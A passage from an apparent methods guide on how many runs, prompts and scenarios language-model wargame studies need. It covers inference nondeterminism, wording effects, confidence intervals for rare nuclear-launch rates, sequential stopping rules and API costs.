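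The models in both studies were small, but much larger ones vary too. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post, describes a test in which Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters. The requests produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the researchers replaced the software's arithmetic with routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all the requests produced the same text, according to a forum thread also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds also produced occasional differences, concentrated at a few token positions.

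A single wargame run at temperature zero is not the model's definitive answer, because the next run may diverge where two tokens are almost equally likely. A hundred such runs also can't replace a hundred sampled ones, because many will be exact copies and the rest will differ for reasons that include the load on the service at the time.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that numerical differences also affect output at higher temperatures, because they shift the probabilities from which the software draws. Repetition deals with this fairly well. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem at temperature 0.7, the same reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across set-ups. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

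Researchers who run a model on their own machines can remove most of the numerical variation. One way is to use FP32 arithmetic, which needs about twice the memory and time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes fixed-order arithmetic that is about 34 percent slower and also works with seeds above temperature zero. *MarginGate* (2026) reproduces the same text every time by recalculating only the tokens at risk of changing, which were 15 to 19 percent of the total for two models. Researchers who play a game through a vendor's service can't use any of these methods.

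Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed one model's scores in about half of its token choices when the text was 256 tokens long, and in none when it was 512 tokens long. An experimenter who tested only the longer text would wrongly conclude that the set-up was deterministic.

### Wording and the order of options

Two people who describe the same crisis to a model will use different words. Strictly speaking, each wording is a new condition, and even a synonym can change the model's military advice, though nobody would normally expect it to. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the size of this effect in five models from 2023 and 2024. Their study remains a standard reference for variation in language-model wargames, although newer models have long since replaced those it tested.

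One study used the Taiwan Strait game of Lamparth and colleagues but removed the menu, so the models wrote their recommendations freely. For each simulation, it took 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.0, compared all 190 pairs, and averaged the differences into one inconsistency score. It ran 20 simulations per model. The differences were measured with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using the numerical representations that a language model assigns to their words. On the inconsistency scale, two identical texts score 0 and two unrelated texts score about 1.

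Shrivastava and colleagues had a model answer general-knowledge questions and then alter its answers, to find out what intermediate inconsistency scores mean. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the structure gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ in meaning.

All five models' advice varied far more than synonyms or reordering could explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, with a score of 0.73, the first proposed talks at the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer. The second proposed a closed session of the Security Council, $200 million for automated defense systems and permission for crews to use non-lethal force.

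However, the score compares texts, and different texts can recommend the same decision. A pair of GPT-3.5 Turbo answers scored 0.39, above the average for a changed meaning. Both recommended contacting the other side to de-escalate and negotiate while protecting American personnel, and a president would probably treat them as the same advice. The reference values also come from trivia answers and may not carry over to crisis recommendations. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model sometimes recommends war should also count how often it does.

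Shrivastava and colleagues then repeated the test with the four OpenAI models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Inconsistency fell steadily as the temperature fell, but even at 0.2 it stayed above the level they expected from texts with similar meanings.

Finally, they set the temperature to zero and varied the prompt. In the first variation, they wrote two alternatives for each line of the briefing and combined them at random into 20 equivalent prompts. In the second, they changed the crisis, the country that the model advised, or its role, which was either adviser or automated decision-maker with the final word. The abstract claims that equivalent wordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling. The detailed results support a narrower claim:

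| Changes to the prompt, at temperature zero | Resulting inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | Similar to sampling at 0.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; lower for GPT-4 |
| Different crisis, role or country | Similar to sampling at 0.6 to 0.8 for three models; similar to 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo |

In every model tested, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning caused less inconsistency than sampling at the default temperature of 1.0. Only larger changes to the prompt caused nearly as much, and in those cases different advice was arguably appropriate. The temperature-zero tests used a single answer per prompt, so some of the variation that Shrivastava and colleagues attributed to wording could come from numerical differences between runs. Repeating one prompt 20 times at temperature zero would show how much.

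The models' consistency ranking also depended on the test. GPT-4 was the least consistent at temperature 1.0, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent under rewording. When the models had to rank 19 fixed options instead of writing freely, GPT-4 was among the most consistent. A claim that one model is more consistent than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the source of variation and the form of the answer.

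The order of the options in a menu, like the rest of the wording, can affect how much the answers vary. Shrivastava and colleagues listed 19 options roughly from least to most escalatory, then reversed the list for GPT-4o mini. The model's rankings agreed more closely with one another in the reversed order. This doesn't show whether the model favors options near the top of the list, which an analyst could test by comparing each option's average rank under both orders.

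Added instructions can have a much larger effect than rewording. When Elbaum and Panter told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, a bigger drop than the lowest temperature produced. Adding a summary of escalation research, about 50 words long, lowered the average by only 8 percent but narrowed the range of scores from almost 12 points to 7. A prompt can change the average, the spread, or both. Designing a study therefore includes deciding how to divide the runs between different prompts and repetitions of the same one.

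### Dice, adjudicators and opponents

A harness that rolls dice adds randomness on purpose. Suppose a model orders the same attack in every run, and a die roll decides whether the attack succeeds. Half the runs might end in victory and half in defeat, and a report that gives only the outcomes would make the model look erratic. The experimenter can separate the effect of the dice from variation in the model's decisions by scoring the orders as well as the results, or by using the same dice rolls in every run so that any remaining differences have another cause.

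Some of the harness's randomness is accidental. If a reply doesn't fit the required format or arrives too late, the program may request another or substitute a default move such as "no action". Both problems may be more common with long replies, which a model may write more often in tense situations. A default of "no action" would then make the model look calm when it was not. Counting retries and substitutions in each run makes this error visible.

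In the game that Elbaum and Panter adapted, a language model acts as adjudicator. At the end of each day, it reads the actions of all eight nations and updates a description of the world, which every nation reads the next morning. The adjudicator can phrase the same events differently from run to run. If it calls a naval exercise "routine" in one run and "provocative" in another, every player's prompt for the next day will differ between the two runs. A change in the shared description reaches all the players at once, whereas a change in one nation's reasoning affects the others only through its actions.

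Elbaum and Panter scored complete games, so their results combine the adjudicator's variation with that of the players. The program also passed the temperature to the model with every call. If those calls included the one that wrote the daily description, a steadier adjudicator could explain some of the calmer play at low temperatures. An experimenter could measure the adjudicator's variation separately, with little compute, by submitting one day's orders a hundred times and counting the different situations that result. Where the variation is large, fixed rules could determine the most important outcomes, such as whether a ship sinks, and the model could write only the description.

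A language model playing the opponent also adds variation, because it can reply differently to identical moves. A scripted opponent gives the same reply to the same move, so any difference between runs must start elsewhere. When one model plays every side, the result describes how copies of that model interact and may not predict how it would behave against a person or another model. The choice of scripted opponent also affects the result. In *Legal Is Not Good*, nimble-decision did much better against one reference opponent than against the other.

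### When the model changes behind its name

Chupilkin pointed out that vendors can alter a model without notice. They can also route a request to a different version, or change the number format and software used to run it. Each of these would change the probabilities that the model assigns, and setting the seed or temperature cannot prevent it. Outsiders have difficulty finding out how often this happens.

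How much a model update distorts a study's results depends on when it occurs. Suppose a model launches a nuclear weapon in 10 percent of runs before an update and 30 percent after it. A team that plays 50 games before the update and 50 after it would expect about 20 launches, and the overall rate of 20 percent would describe neither version. If the team had also used one prompt before the update and another after it, the difference in launch rates would look like an effect of the prompt.

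Open-weight models are safer in this respect because a researcher can keep a copy, but the model's name alone is still not enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different providers. The providers probably compress the weights differently, use different software, or put the prompt in a different template. Shrivastava and colleagues listed dated versions such as gpt-4-0613, which is better than writing "GPT-4". Sending the same standard prompts at the start, middle and end of a study would reveal a large change, but probably not a small one. Freezing versions and logging every reply belong in the plan researchers write before the first run.

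### How one difference grows over a game

Each of these sources can have a small effect on any given turn, but an interactive game carries differences forward into later prompts. A different word may not matter if the harness parses the same action from it. Once it leads to a different action, even a perfectly consistent model will be responding to different prompts in the two runs.

Two runs of a long game will usually differ somewhere, even with a very consistent model, because the game involves so many decisions. Eight nations over 14 days make 112 sets of decisions. If two runs that have agreed so far have a 98 percent chance of agreeing on the next set, the chance that they agree on all 112 is 0.98^112, or about 10 percent.

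Whether the gap then widens depends on how the players react to each other. Suppose, in a simplified game, that each side answers with 1.2 times the escalation it last faced. One extra point of escalation on the first turn becomes 1.2^13, or almost 11 points, by the fourteenth. If each side answers with 0.8 times what it faced, the extra point shrinks to less than 0.1. Runs that begin almost identically will therefore end in a wide range of ways if players slightly exceed each other's escalation, and will converge if players calm each other down. Elbaum and Panter's results look more like the first case. By the last day, the average score per nation was 11.1 at temperature 1.0 and 6.7 at the lowest temperature. This gap of 4.4 points was larger than the average gap over the whole game, which was about 3 points.

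Scripted events can hide how differences between runs grow from move to move. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a second move in which an American ship had fired on Chinese vessels, and the models answered more consistently than in the first move. They suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. However, every second move followed the same fixed first answer, so differences from the first move could not carry over. The test therefore measures how much the models vary at a given point, which is likely to be less than the variation between complete games.

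An experimenter can directly measure how differences between runs grow by saving a game at some turn and playing many continuations from it. If the continuations from turn 10 end in much the same way, while complete games from turn 1 end very differently from one another, then the early turns largely decide the outcome. Repeating the test on several saved games would show whether runs diverge at particular decisions, such as the first use of force.

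## How many runs are needed

The formula for the number of runs depends on whether a study estimates a rate or an average, makes a comparison, or claims that something almost never happens. All the formulas assume that the runs repeat one unchanged condition, that no game influences another, and that each game yields one result, such as a score or a yes or no.

### Estimating a rate

If an experimenter plays one run and it ends in a nuclear strike, the exact 95 percent interval for the model's launch rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. The interval contains every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. It excludes rates below 2.5 percent because a model with such a rate would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of launching in a single run. It extends to 100 percent because a model that always launches would produce the same result.

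With five launches in ten runs, the exact interval is about 19 to 81 percent and the Wilson interval is about 24 to 76 percent. The exact interval is wider because the method is deliberately cautious. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a guide to testing AI systems that write software, recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes because the simplest textbook interval performs poorly when the rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

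For planning, a simpler approximation is enough. A yes-or-no outcome with true rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so an estimate from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). The margin m, the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95 percent interval, is about 1.96 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / m²

The experimenter doesn't know p in advance, but p(1−p) is largest at 50 percent, so 50 percent is the safe assumption. About 96 runs then give a margin of 10 percentage points, and 385 runs give a margin of 5. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. If pilot runs suggest a rate near 10 percent, 139 runs are enough for a margin of 5 points.

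A few repeats per prompt can still be useful when an experiment covers many prompts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. All five answers were the same on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even five identical answers are compatible with a model that gives that answer anywhere from 48 to 100 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore shows little about how a model usually answers any single prompt, and its conclusions rest on averages over dozens of scenarios.

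### Estimating an average score

For an average, the standard deviation of single games (SD) takes the place of √(p(1−p)):

n = (1.96 × SD / m)²

The SD has to come from pilot runs or from an earlier study of a similar game. The ten invented games in the first section had an SD of 2.45 points. With that SD, the margin of error is 1 point for 24 runs and half a point for 93 runs.

A pilot of ten games gives only a rough estimate of the SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for this SD runs from about 1.7 to 4.5, so the number of runs needed for a margin of 1 point could be from 11 to 77. A careful planner would use a value toward the upper end, such as the 80 percent upper confidence limit of about 3.2, which gives 39 runs.

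Rare extreme games cause a worse problem. Suppose that one game in fifty also includes a nuclear strike, which adds 60 points to its score. The SD then rises from 2.45 to about 8.7, and a margin of 1 point requires about 295 runs. A pilot of ten games has an 82 percent chance of containing no strike, and an experimenter relying on such a pilot would plan only a few dozen runs. An experimenter who suspects that such games occur should report the rate of nuclear use separately and choose a sample size large enough to estimate that rate.

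A published range of scores can replace a pilot for estimating the standard deviation (SD). Elbaum and Panter's ten runs at temperature 1.0 had scores from about 1 to 12, with an average of 6.37. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 SDs on average, which suggests an SD near 3.6. The margin of error on their average is therefore about 2.6 points at 95% confidence, and reducing it to 1 point would have taken about 50 runs.

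### Comparing two conditions

A comparison needs enough runs to separate a real difference from chance. Power is the probability that the experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and the usual target is 80 percent. For two rates p₁ and p₂, with p̄ as their average, the number of runs in each condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

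The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, because 80 percent of a standard bell curve lies below 0.84. For 90 percent power, the value is 1.28.

| True rates in the two conditions | Runs per condition, 80% power | Runs per condition, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 | 26 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 124 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 519 |
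| 10% and 30% | 62 | 82 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 266 |
| 2% and 5% | 588 | 787 |

These figures are slightly too low if the analyst uses Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts. Detecting a difference between 50 and 70 percent with that test takes about 103 runs per condition.

Before playing, the experimenter has to choose the size of difference to detect, and the best choice is the smallest one that would matter. If a change of prompt would interest a defense ministry only if it cut nuclear use from 50 percent to 30 percent or less, 93 runs of each prompt are enough, though a smaller effect may go unnoticed.

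For two average scores that differ by d, the corresponding formula at 80 percent power is:

n = 7.85 × (SD₁² + SD₂²) / d²

Elbaum and Panter's ranges give rough estimates of run-to-run variation. The score fell by about 3 points from temperature 1.0 to the lowest setting. An experimenter expecting a drop of that size would need about 13 runs per condition, so the study's ten were nearly enough. The 50-word summary of escalation research lowered the average by only half a point. Detecting a true effect that small would take about 550 runs per condition, so ten runs can't show whether the prompt affects the average.

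Too few runs can also make a difference seem to disappear. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. Each tested model played France in 20 games. Without messages between players, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, with a p-value of 0.021 (the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good). With messages, the gap was 0.65 points and the p-value 0.79. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players may hold it back in games with negotiation. But if the p-values come from ordinary t-tests, the 95% confidence interval for the gap with messages runs from about −4 to 6 points. That range includes 3.1, so there are too few games with messages to show that o3's advantage shrank. Detecting a true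 gap of 0.65 points would take around 2,000 games per model.

### Rare and absent events

A model that never launches in an experiment may still launch occasionally. If its true launch rate is p, the chance of n runs without a launch is (1−p)^n. The upper 95 percent confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

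With 0 launches in 10 runs, the exact upper limit on the launch rate is about 26 percent. With 0 in 100, it is 3 percent. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes 299 runs with no launches, 473 runs in total if there is one launch, and 628 if there are two.

A model can meet the standard of launching in fewer than 1 percent of games and still be unlikely to complete 300 games without a launch. If its true launch rate is 0.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of doing so. Even at a true rate of 0.1 percent, it fails about a quarter of the time. A team that wants to show that a model meets the standard should plan for more than 300 games and allow a few launches.

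Elbaum and Panter's results show how little ten games can establish about rare events. At temperature 1.0 with the standard prompt, nations took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions each per game. When instructed to think about de-escalation first, they took none in any game. Ten games without nuclear use are compatible with a model that uses nuclear weapons in as many as 26 percent of its games. If the true rate were 10 percent, ten games would all be free of nuclear use about 35 percent of the time.

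The comparison with the baseline is also uncertain. An average of 0.08 over eight nations and ten games amounts to about six nuclear actions in total. Elbaum and Panter don't report how many of the ten baseline games contained them. If the six actions came in six different games, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.011 for 6 games against 0. If they came in three games, the p-value is 0.21, and if they all came in one game, the experiment provides almost no evidence that the prompt prevents nuclear use. Actions in one game are linked, so the roughly 2,500 separate actions can't be treated as independent runs to get a rate near 0.1 percent.

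The bootstrap also fails when no launches are observed, because resampling those games can't produce one. Its interval runs from 0 to 0, so the analyst should use the exact formula instead.

Recent models rarely choose nuclear use in single decisions. The highest rate Jensen and colleagues found was 1.9 percent of answers on the escalation scenarios, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The rate over a whole game could be much higher. If it were similarly low, telling a 2 percent rate from a 1 percent rate would take about 2,300 runs per condition.

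### Stopping early without spoiling the result

A fixed number of runs can waste money when the answer is clear early. But if an experimenter computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after every game and stops when it looks satisfactory, the guarantee no longer holds, because it applies only when the number of runs is chosen in advance. Several designs allow early stopping and keep the guarantee.

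The simplest stopping rule applies to a pass-or-fail test. If a team plans to play 299 games and call the launch rate below 1 percent only if no game includes a launch, it can stop at the first launch, because the test has already failed. A model with a true launch rate of 5 percent would fail after about 20 games on average. If the first launch comes in the seventh game, the team shouldn't report a rate of 14 percent, because the estimate is too high on average when a sample ends at the first launch.

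For comparisons, medical researchers often plan a small number of interim looks and demand stronger evidence at each. In Pocock's design with two looks, the experimenter declares a difference if the p-value is below 0.029 at either one. To compare 50 with 70 percent at the usual power, the experimenter would look after 52 runs per condition and, if the first look is inconclusive, again after 104. If the rates are 50 and 70 percent, almost half of experiments end at the first look, and the average is about 80 runs per condition instead of 93. If the rates are equal, the experiment almost always goes to 104.

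Experimenters who want to check the results after every game can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95 percent probability, all contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe one based on betting. For each candidate rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that rate before each game, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. The gambler who bets against the true rate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so each interval contains only the rates whose gamblers have not reached that amount.

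For repeated runs of one condition, spreading the bets evenly over all possible rates gives a rule that fits in a short spreadsheet. After n games, the interval includes every rate that gives the observed number of launches a probability greater than 0.05/(n+1). With 5 launches in 10 games, it runs from 13 to 87 percent, compared with 24 to 76 for the Wilson interval. With 50 in 100, it runs from about 34 to 66 percent, compared with 40 to 60. Reaching a margin of 10 points at a rate of 50 percent takes about 274 games instead of 96. Better bets can narrow the gap, but being free to stop at any moment always requires some extra games.

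SafeLLM4SE takes a looser approach. The user sets a minimum number of runs, a target interval width and a token budget. The software then adds one run at a time, recomputes an ordinary interval and stops when the interval is narrow enough or the budget is spent. Hsu and Shekhar warn that ordinary intervals may not keep their guaranteed coverage under this kind of stopping, and *CELEUS* (2026) makes the same objection to other methods for efficient testing. The problem is probably smaller than when a team stops as soon as a difference becomes significant, because a rule based on width doesn't directly favor one answer. The software can still stop too soon if the early games happen to be quiet, since intervals are narrowest near 0 percent. A high minimum number of runs would reduce that risk.

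Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when a Bayesian credible interval is narrow enough. The interval combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely rate, so its meaning depends on that assumption but not on when the experimenter stops. In nine tests of about 2,000 planned trials each, the software would have cut the number of trials by 57 to 97 percent. The shortened estimates differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Part of the reduction came from planning more trials than the requested precision required. For a rate of 5 percent, the formula for independent runs gives about 360 trials at that precision.

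Rare events require more caution, because the interval around a rate near zero becomes narrow before the experimenter has done enough runs to see the event. When the measured rate is below 1 percent, Pilditch's software therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. A wargame designer could instead set a minimum of 300 runs in advance.

### The price of a game

Companies charge for models by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Repeated text that the company has stored, called cached input, is much cheaper. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a study of models playing board games, gives the cost C of one player's game as:

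C = [p_in × (I − H) + p_cache × H + p_out × O] / 1,000,000

Here I is the number of input tokens, H is how many of those are cached, O is the number of output tokens, and each p is a price per million tokens. O includes the hidden reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

Elbaum and Panter's game provides realistic quantities for estimating token use. They called the model over 1,300 times for ten games, or about 130 times per game, with a prompt of about 1,800 words, or roughly 2,400 tokens. That makes 312,000 input tokens per game. If each reply takes 500 tokens plus 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, output comes to 325,000 tokens per game. The 500 and 2,000 are assumptions that a pilot run would replace with measurements. The visible output, 65,000 tokens, is similar to the written reasoning in Payne's study, which works out at about 50,000 tokens per game.

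TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade site's price summary, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output. It lists the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build models of living tissue, gives $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Without caching or discounts, the costs are roughly as follows.

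| Aim | Games | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 1 | $15.50 | $3.90 | $0.19 |
| Compare 50% with 70% | 186 | $2,900 | $720 | $36 |
| Show a rate below 1% | 300 | $4,600 | $1,160 | $58 |
| Compare 1% with 2% | about 4,600 | $72,000 | $18,000 | $900 |

Hidden reasoning accounts for about $10.40 of the $15.50, and according to TecAdmin, users can't turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2. Caching reduces only the $2.50 spent on input. Batch processing saves more, because the company charges half price for answers it returns later. A whole game can't go through in one batch, because each simulated day depends on the day before, but an experimenter can run several hundred games in parallel and submit one day of every game in each batch.

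Actual bills for Diplomacy, another long game, were similar. Duffy and colleagues paid $15 to $250 for each model's 20 games, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game at 2025 prices. They also reduced costs by replaying single phases from a saved position, 30 to 120 times each. Each replay takes about one eightieth of the tokens of a full game, but the result describes only that moment in the game.

Prices change too quickly for such tables to last. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 and $6 per million tokens and cut it to $0.20 and $1.20 five weeks later (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Prices can also rise. TecAdmin lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at double its launch price from December. Studies are easier to compare if they report tokens as well as dollars.

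Testing the harness with a cheap model can help prevent a parsing error from wasting expensive runs, but the cheap model can't replace the expensive one in the experiment itself.

### Fixed numbers such as 100 runs

Many studies use a round number of runs per condition. In *SafeLLM4SE*, Ortin rejects rules such as "always run the benchmark 100 times" as arbitrary, because they ignore how much the results vary. The table below gives the precision that various fixed numbers of runs provide for yes-or-no outcomes.

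| Runs per condition | Margin for a rate near 50% | Upper limit if the event never occurs | Difference from 50% detectable at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points | 26% | none reliably |
| 30 | 17 points | 9.5% | about 33 points |
| 50 | 13 points | 5.8% | about 27 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 3.0% | about 19 points |
| 300 | 6 points | 1.0% | about 11 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3% | about 6 points |

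Some researchers have justified their fixed numbers of runs, but their reasons don't carry over to wargames. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) had a model rate one image 5,000 times, drew subsets of increasing size and settled on 50 runs, where the error curve seemed to flatten. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the curve never becomes flat, and the point where it seems to flatten depends on the scale of the graph. Fifty runs may well have been precise enough for those ratings, but a yes-or-no outcome in a wargame would still have a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

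*ReasonBENCH* (2025) used a power analysis to choose 30 runs per configuration. It was testing whether scores on reasoning tests vary by more than a set amount between runs, and 30 runs was over three times the minimum needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that about 9 runs per AI agent are enough to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. These numbers are small because each run covers an entire benchmark, so its score already averages many tasks. They imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, whereas a single game with a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of up to 50 points.

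Engineers at the job-search company Indeed recommend only three or five runs per input, but with several hundred inputs. They tested their method by simulating 2,000 experiments with a known correct answer and counting how many of the resulting intervals contained it. A wargame designer can check a planned number of runs the same way, by assuming plausible launch rates, simulating the experiment a few thousand times and counting how often it gives the right answer.

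One hundred runs is a reasonable default for estimating a rate roughly, or for a comparison where only a difference of 20 percentage points or more would matter. Supporting a claim that a model almost never launches takes far more runs, while a pilot meant to find errors in the harness needs fewer. The "few hundred" runs that League and Dawson proposed for their border crisis could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points from a rate of 50 percent.

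## Varying prompts, scenarios and rules

Suppose a model launches a nuclear weapon in 330 of 1,000 runs of one strait crisis. The 95 percent interval for its launch rate is about 30 to 36 percent. That estimate is quite precise, but it covers only one prompt, one scenario and one set of rules. If another designer describes the strait in different words, or moves the crisis to a land border, the model might launch in 10 percent of runs or in 60. The 1,000 runs give no information about the effect of such changes, because they all began with the same text.

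To learn how the model behaves in this kind of crisis, the experimenter has to vary the text and the rules as well as repeat the runs. The experimenter must therefore decide how many scenarios to write, how many wordings of each to use, and how many times to run each wording.

### Dividing the runs

The best division depends on three variances (squared standard deviations). Scenario variance measures how much the model's launch rate differs from one scenario to another. Prompt variance measures how much the rate differs between equivalent wordings of one scenario. Run variance measures how much runs of a single prompt differ from each other. With S scenarios, P prompts in each and R runs of each prompt:

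variance of the mean = scenario variance/S + prompt variance/(S × P) + run variance/(S × P × R)

The standard error is the square root of this total. In an invented example, the variance is 0.04 for scenarios, 0.03 for prompts and 0.15 for runs. These values would fit a model that launches in about a third of its games overall, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenarios. With 1,000 runs of one prompt in one scenario, the total is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.07015, and the standard error is 0.26. With 20 scenarios, 5 prompts per scenario and 10 runs per prompt, the total is 0.04/20 + 0.03/100 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.00245, and the standard error is 0.05. Both experiments use 1,000 runs, but the margin of error for the general launch rate is about 52 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second.

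| Scenarios | Prompts per scenario | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

Ten runs of the single prompt give a standard error of 0.29. A million runs would only reduce it to 0.26, because repetition shrinks only the part of the error that comes from run-to-run variance.

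With the total fixed, new scenarios help most, since each one also brings new wordings and new runs. Writing them takes experts' time, though. If the designer knows what a scenario, a prompt and a run each cost, the most efficient mix is:

R = √[(run variance/prompt variance) × (cost of a prompt/cost of a run)]

P = √[(prompt variance/scenario variance) × (cost of a scenario/cost of a prompt)]

Suppose a run costs $4, a checked paraphrase costs $40 in labor and a new scenario costs $800 in labor. Then R is √50, or about 7, and P is √15, or about 4. Twenty scenarios would need only 560 runs, and the standard error would still be about 0.05.

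The formula assumes that the author words each scenario separately, but many harnesses reuse a few sets of standing instructions in every scenario. A set that makes the model bolder does so in all 20 scenarios, so only adding more sets averages out the effect. If all the prompt variance in the example came from five shared sets of instructions, the standard error would be 0.09 instead of 0.05.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that confidence intervals can be too narrow when they leave out variation between judges and prompts. He had three AI judges score 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Each judge scored every pair under five prompts. In samples of 2,000 pairs, a 95 percent interval from a single judge and a single prompt contained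 the average over all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time. Coverage was better with 100 pairs, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Messing advises readers to treat any interval that reflects only reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Measuring the variances in a pilot

The designer has to estimate the three variances from a pilot, since they aren't known in advance. Suppose a pilot has 5 scenarios, 4 prompts per scenario and 10 runs per prompt, for a total of 200 runs. The designer estimates the run variance by computing the variance among each prompt's 10 runs and averaging it over the 20 prompts. Suppose this estimate is 0.15.

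The average results of the four prompts in a scenario also vary. Suppose their variance is 0.045. Run variance contributes 0.15/10 = 0.015 of that, and subtracting it leaves a prompt variance of 0.03. Suppose also that the five scenario averages have a variance of 0.051. Prompts contribute 0.03/4 and runs 0.15/40, which leaves about 0.04 for the scenarios. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade other systems' answers, gives formulas based on the same subtraction. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the pilot found no detectable variance at that level.

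Five scenarios are too few to estimate the scenario variance well. If scenario averages follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the variance here runs from about 0.007 to past 0.25, the largest value possible for a rate. A pilot with 20 scenarios, 2 prompts per scenario and 5 runs per prompt also takes 200 runs, but it narrows the interval to roughly 0.01 to 0.12.

Random noise can also make a source of variance look larger than it is. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which measures models' preferences with five different instruments, runs the same calculation on synthetic data in which the instrument has no effect and uses the resulting variance share as a baseline for the real one. A wargame designer can simulate games with the same launch rate under every prompt and see how much prompt variance the calculation still produces.

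The largest source of variance differs from task to task. In a safety test that Messing analyzed, the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, differences between questions within the same subject category accounted for 72.2 percent. Neither figure carries over to wargames, but if a model decides the outcomes of moves, the judge result is a good reason to try several models as adjudicator in a pilot.

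Repetition also added little in Messing's safety test. Using three prompts and three judges without repeats cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the original design. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only about 5 percent more, at 120 times the original cost.

### Writing paraphrases

A paraphrased prompt should change only the wording. Under Messing's rules, the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring all stay the same. One of his five MMLU prompts broke these rules by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70 percent, which a designer could easily have mistaken for evidence that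 models are sensitive to wording.

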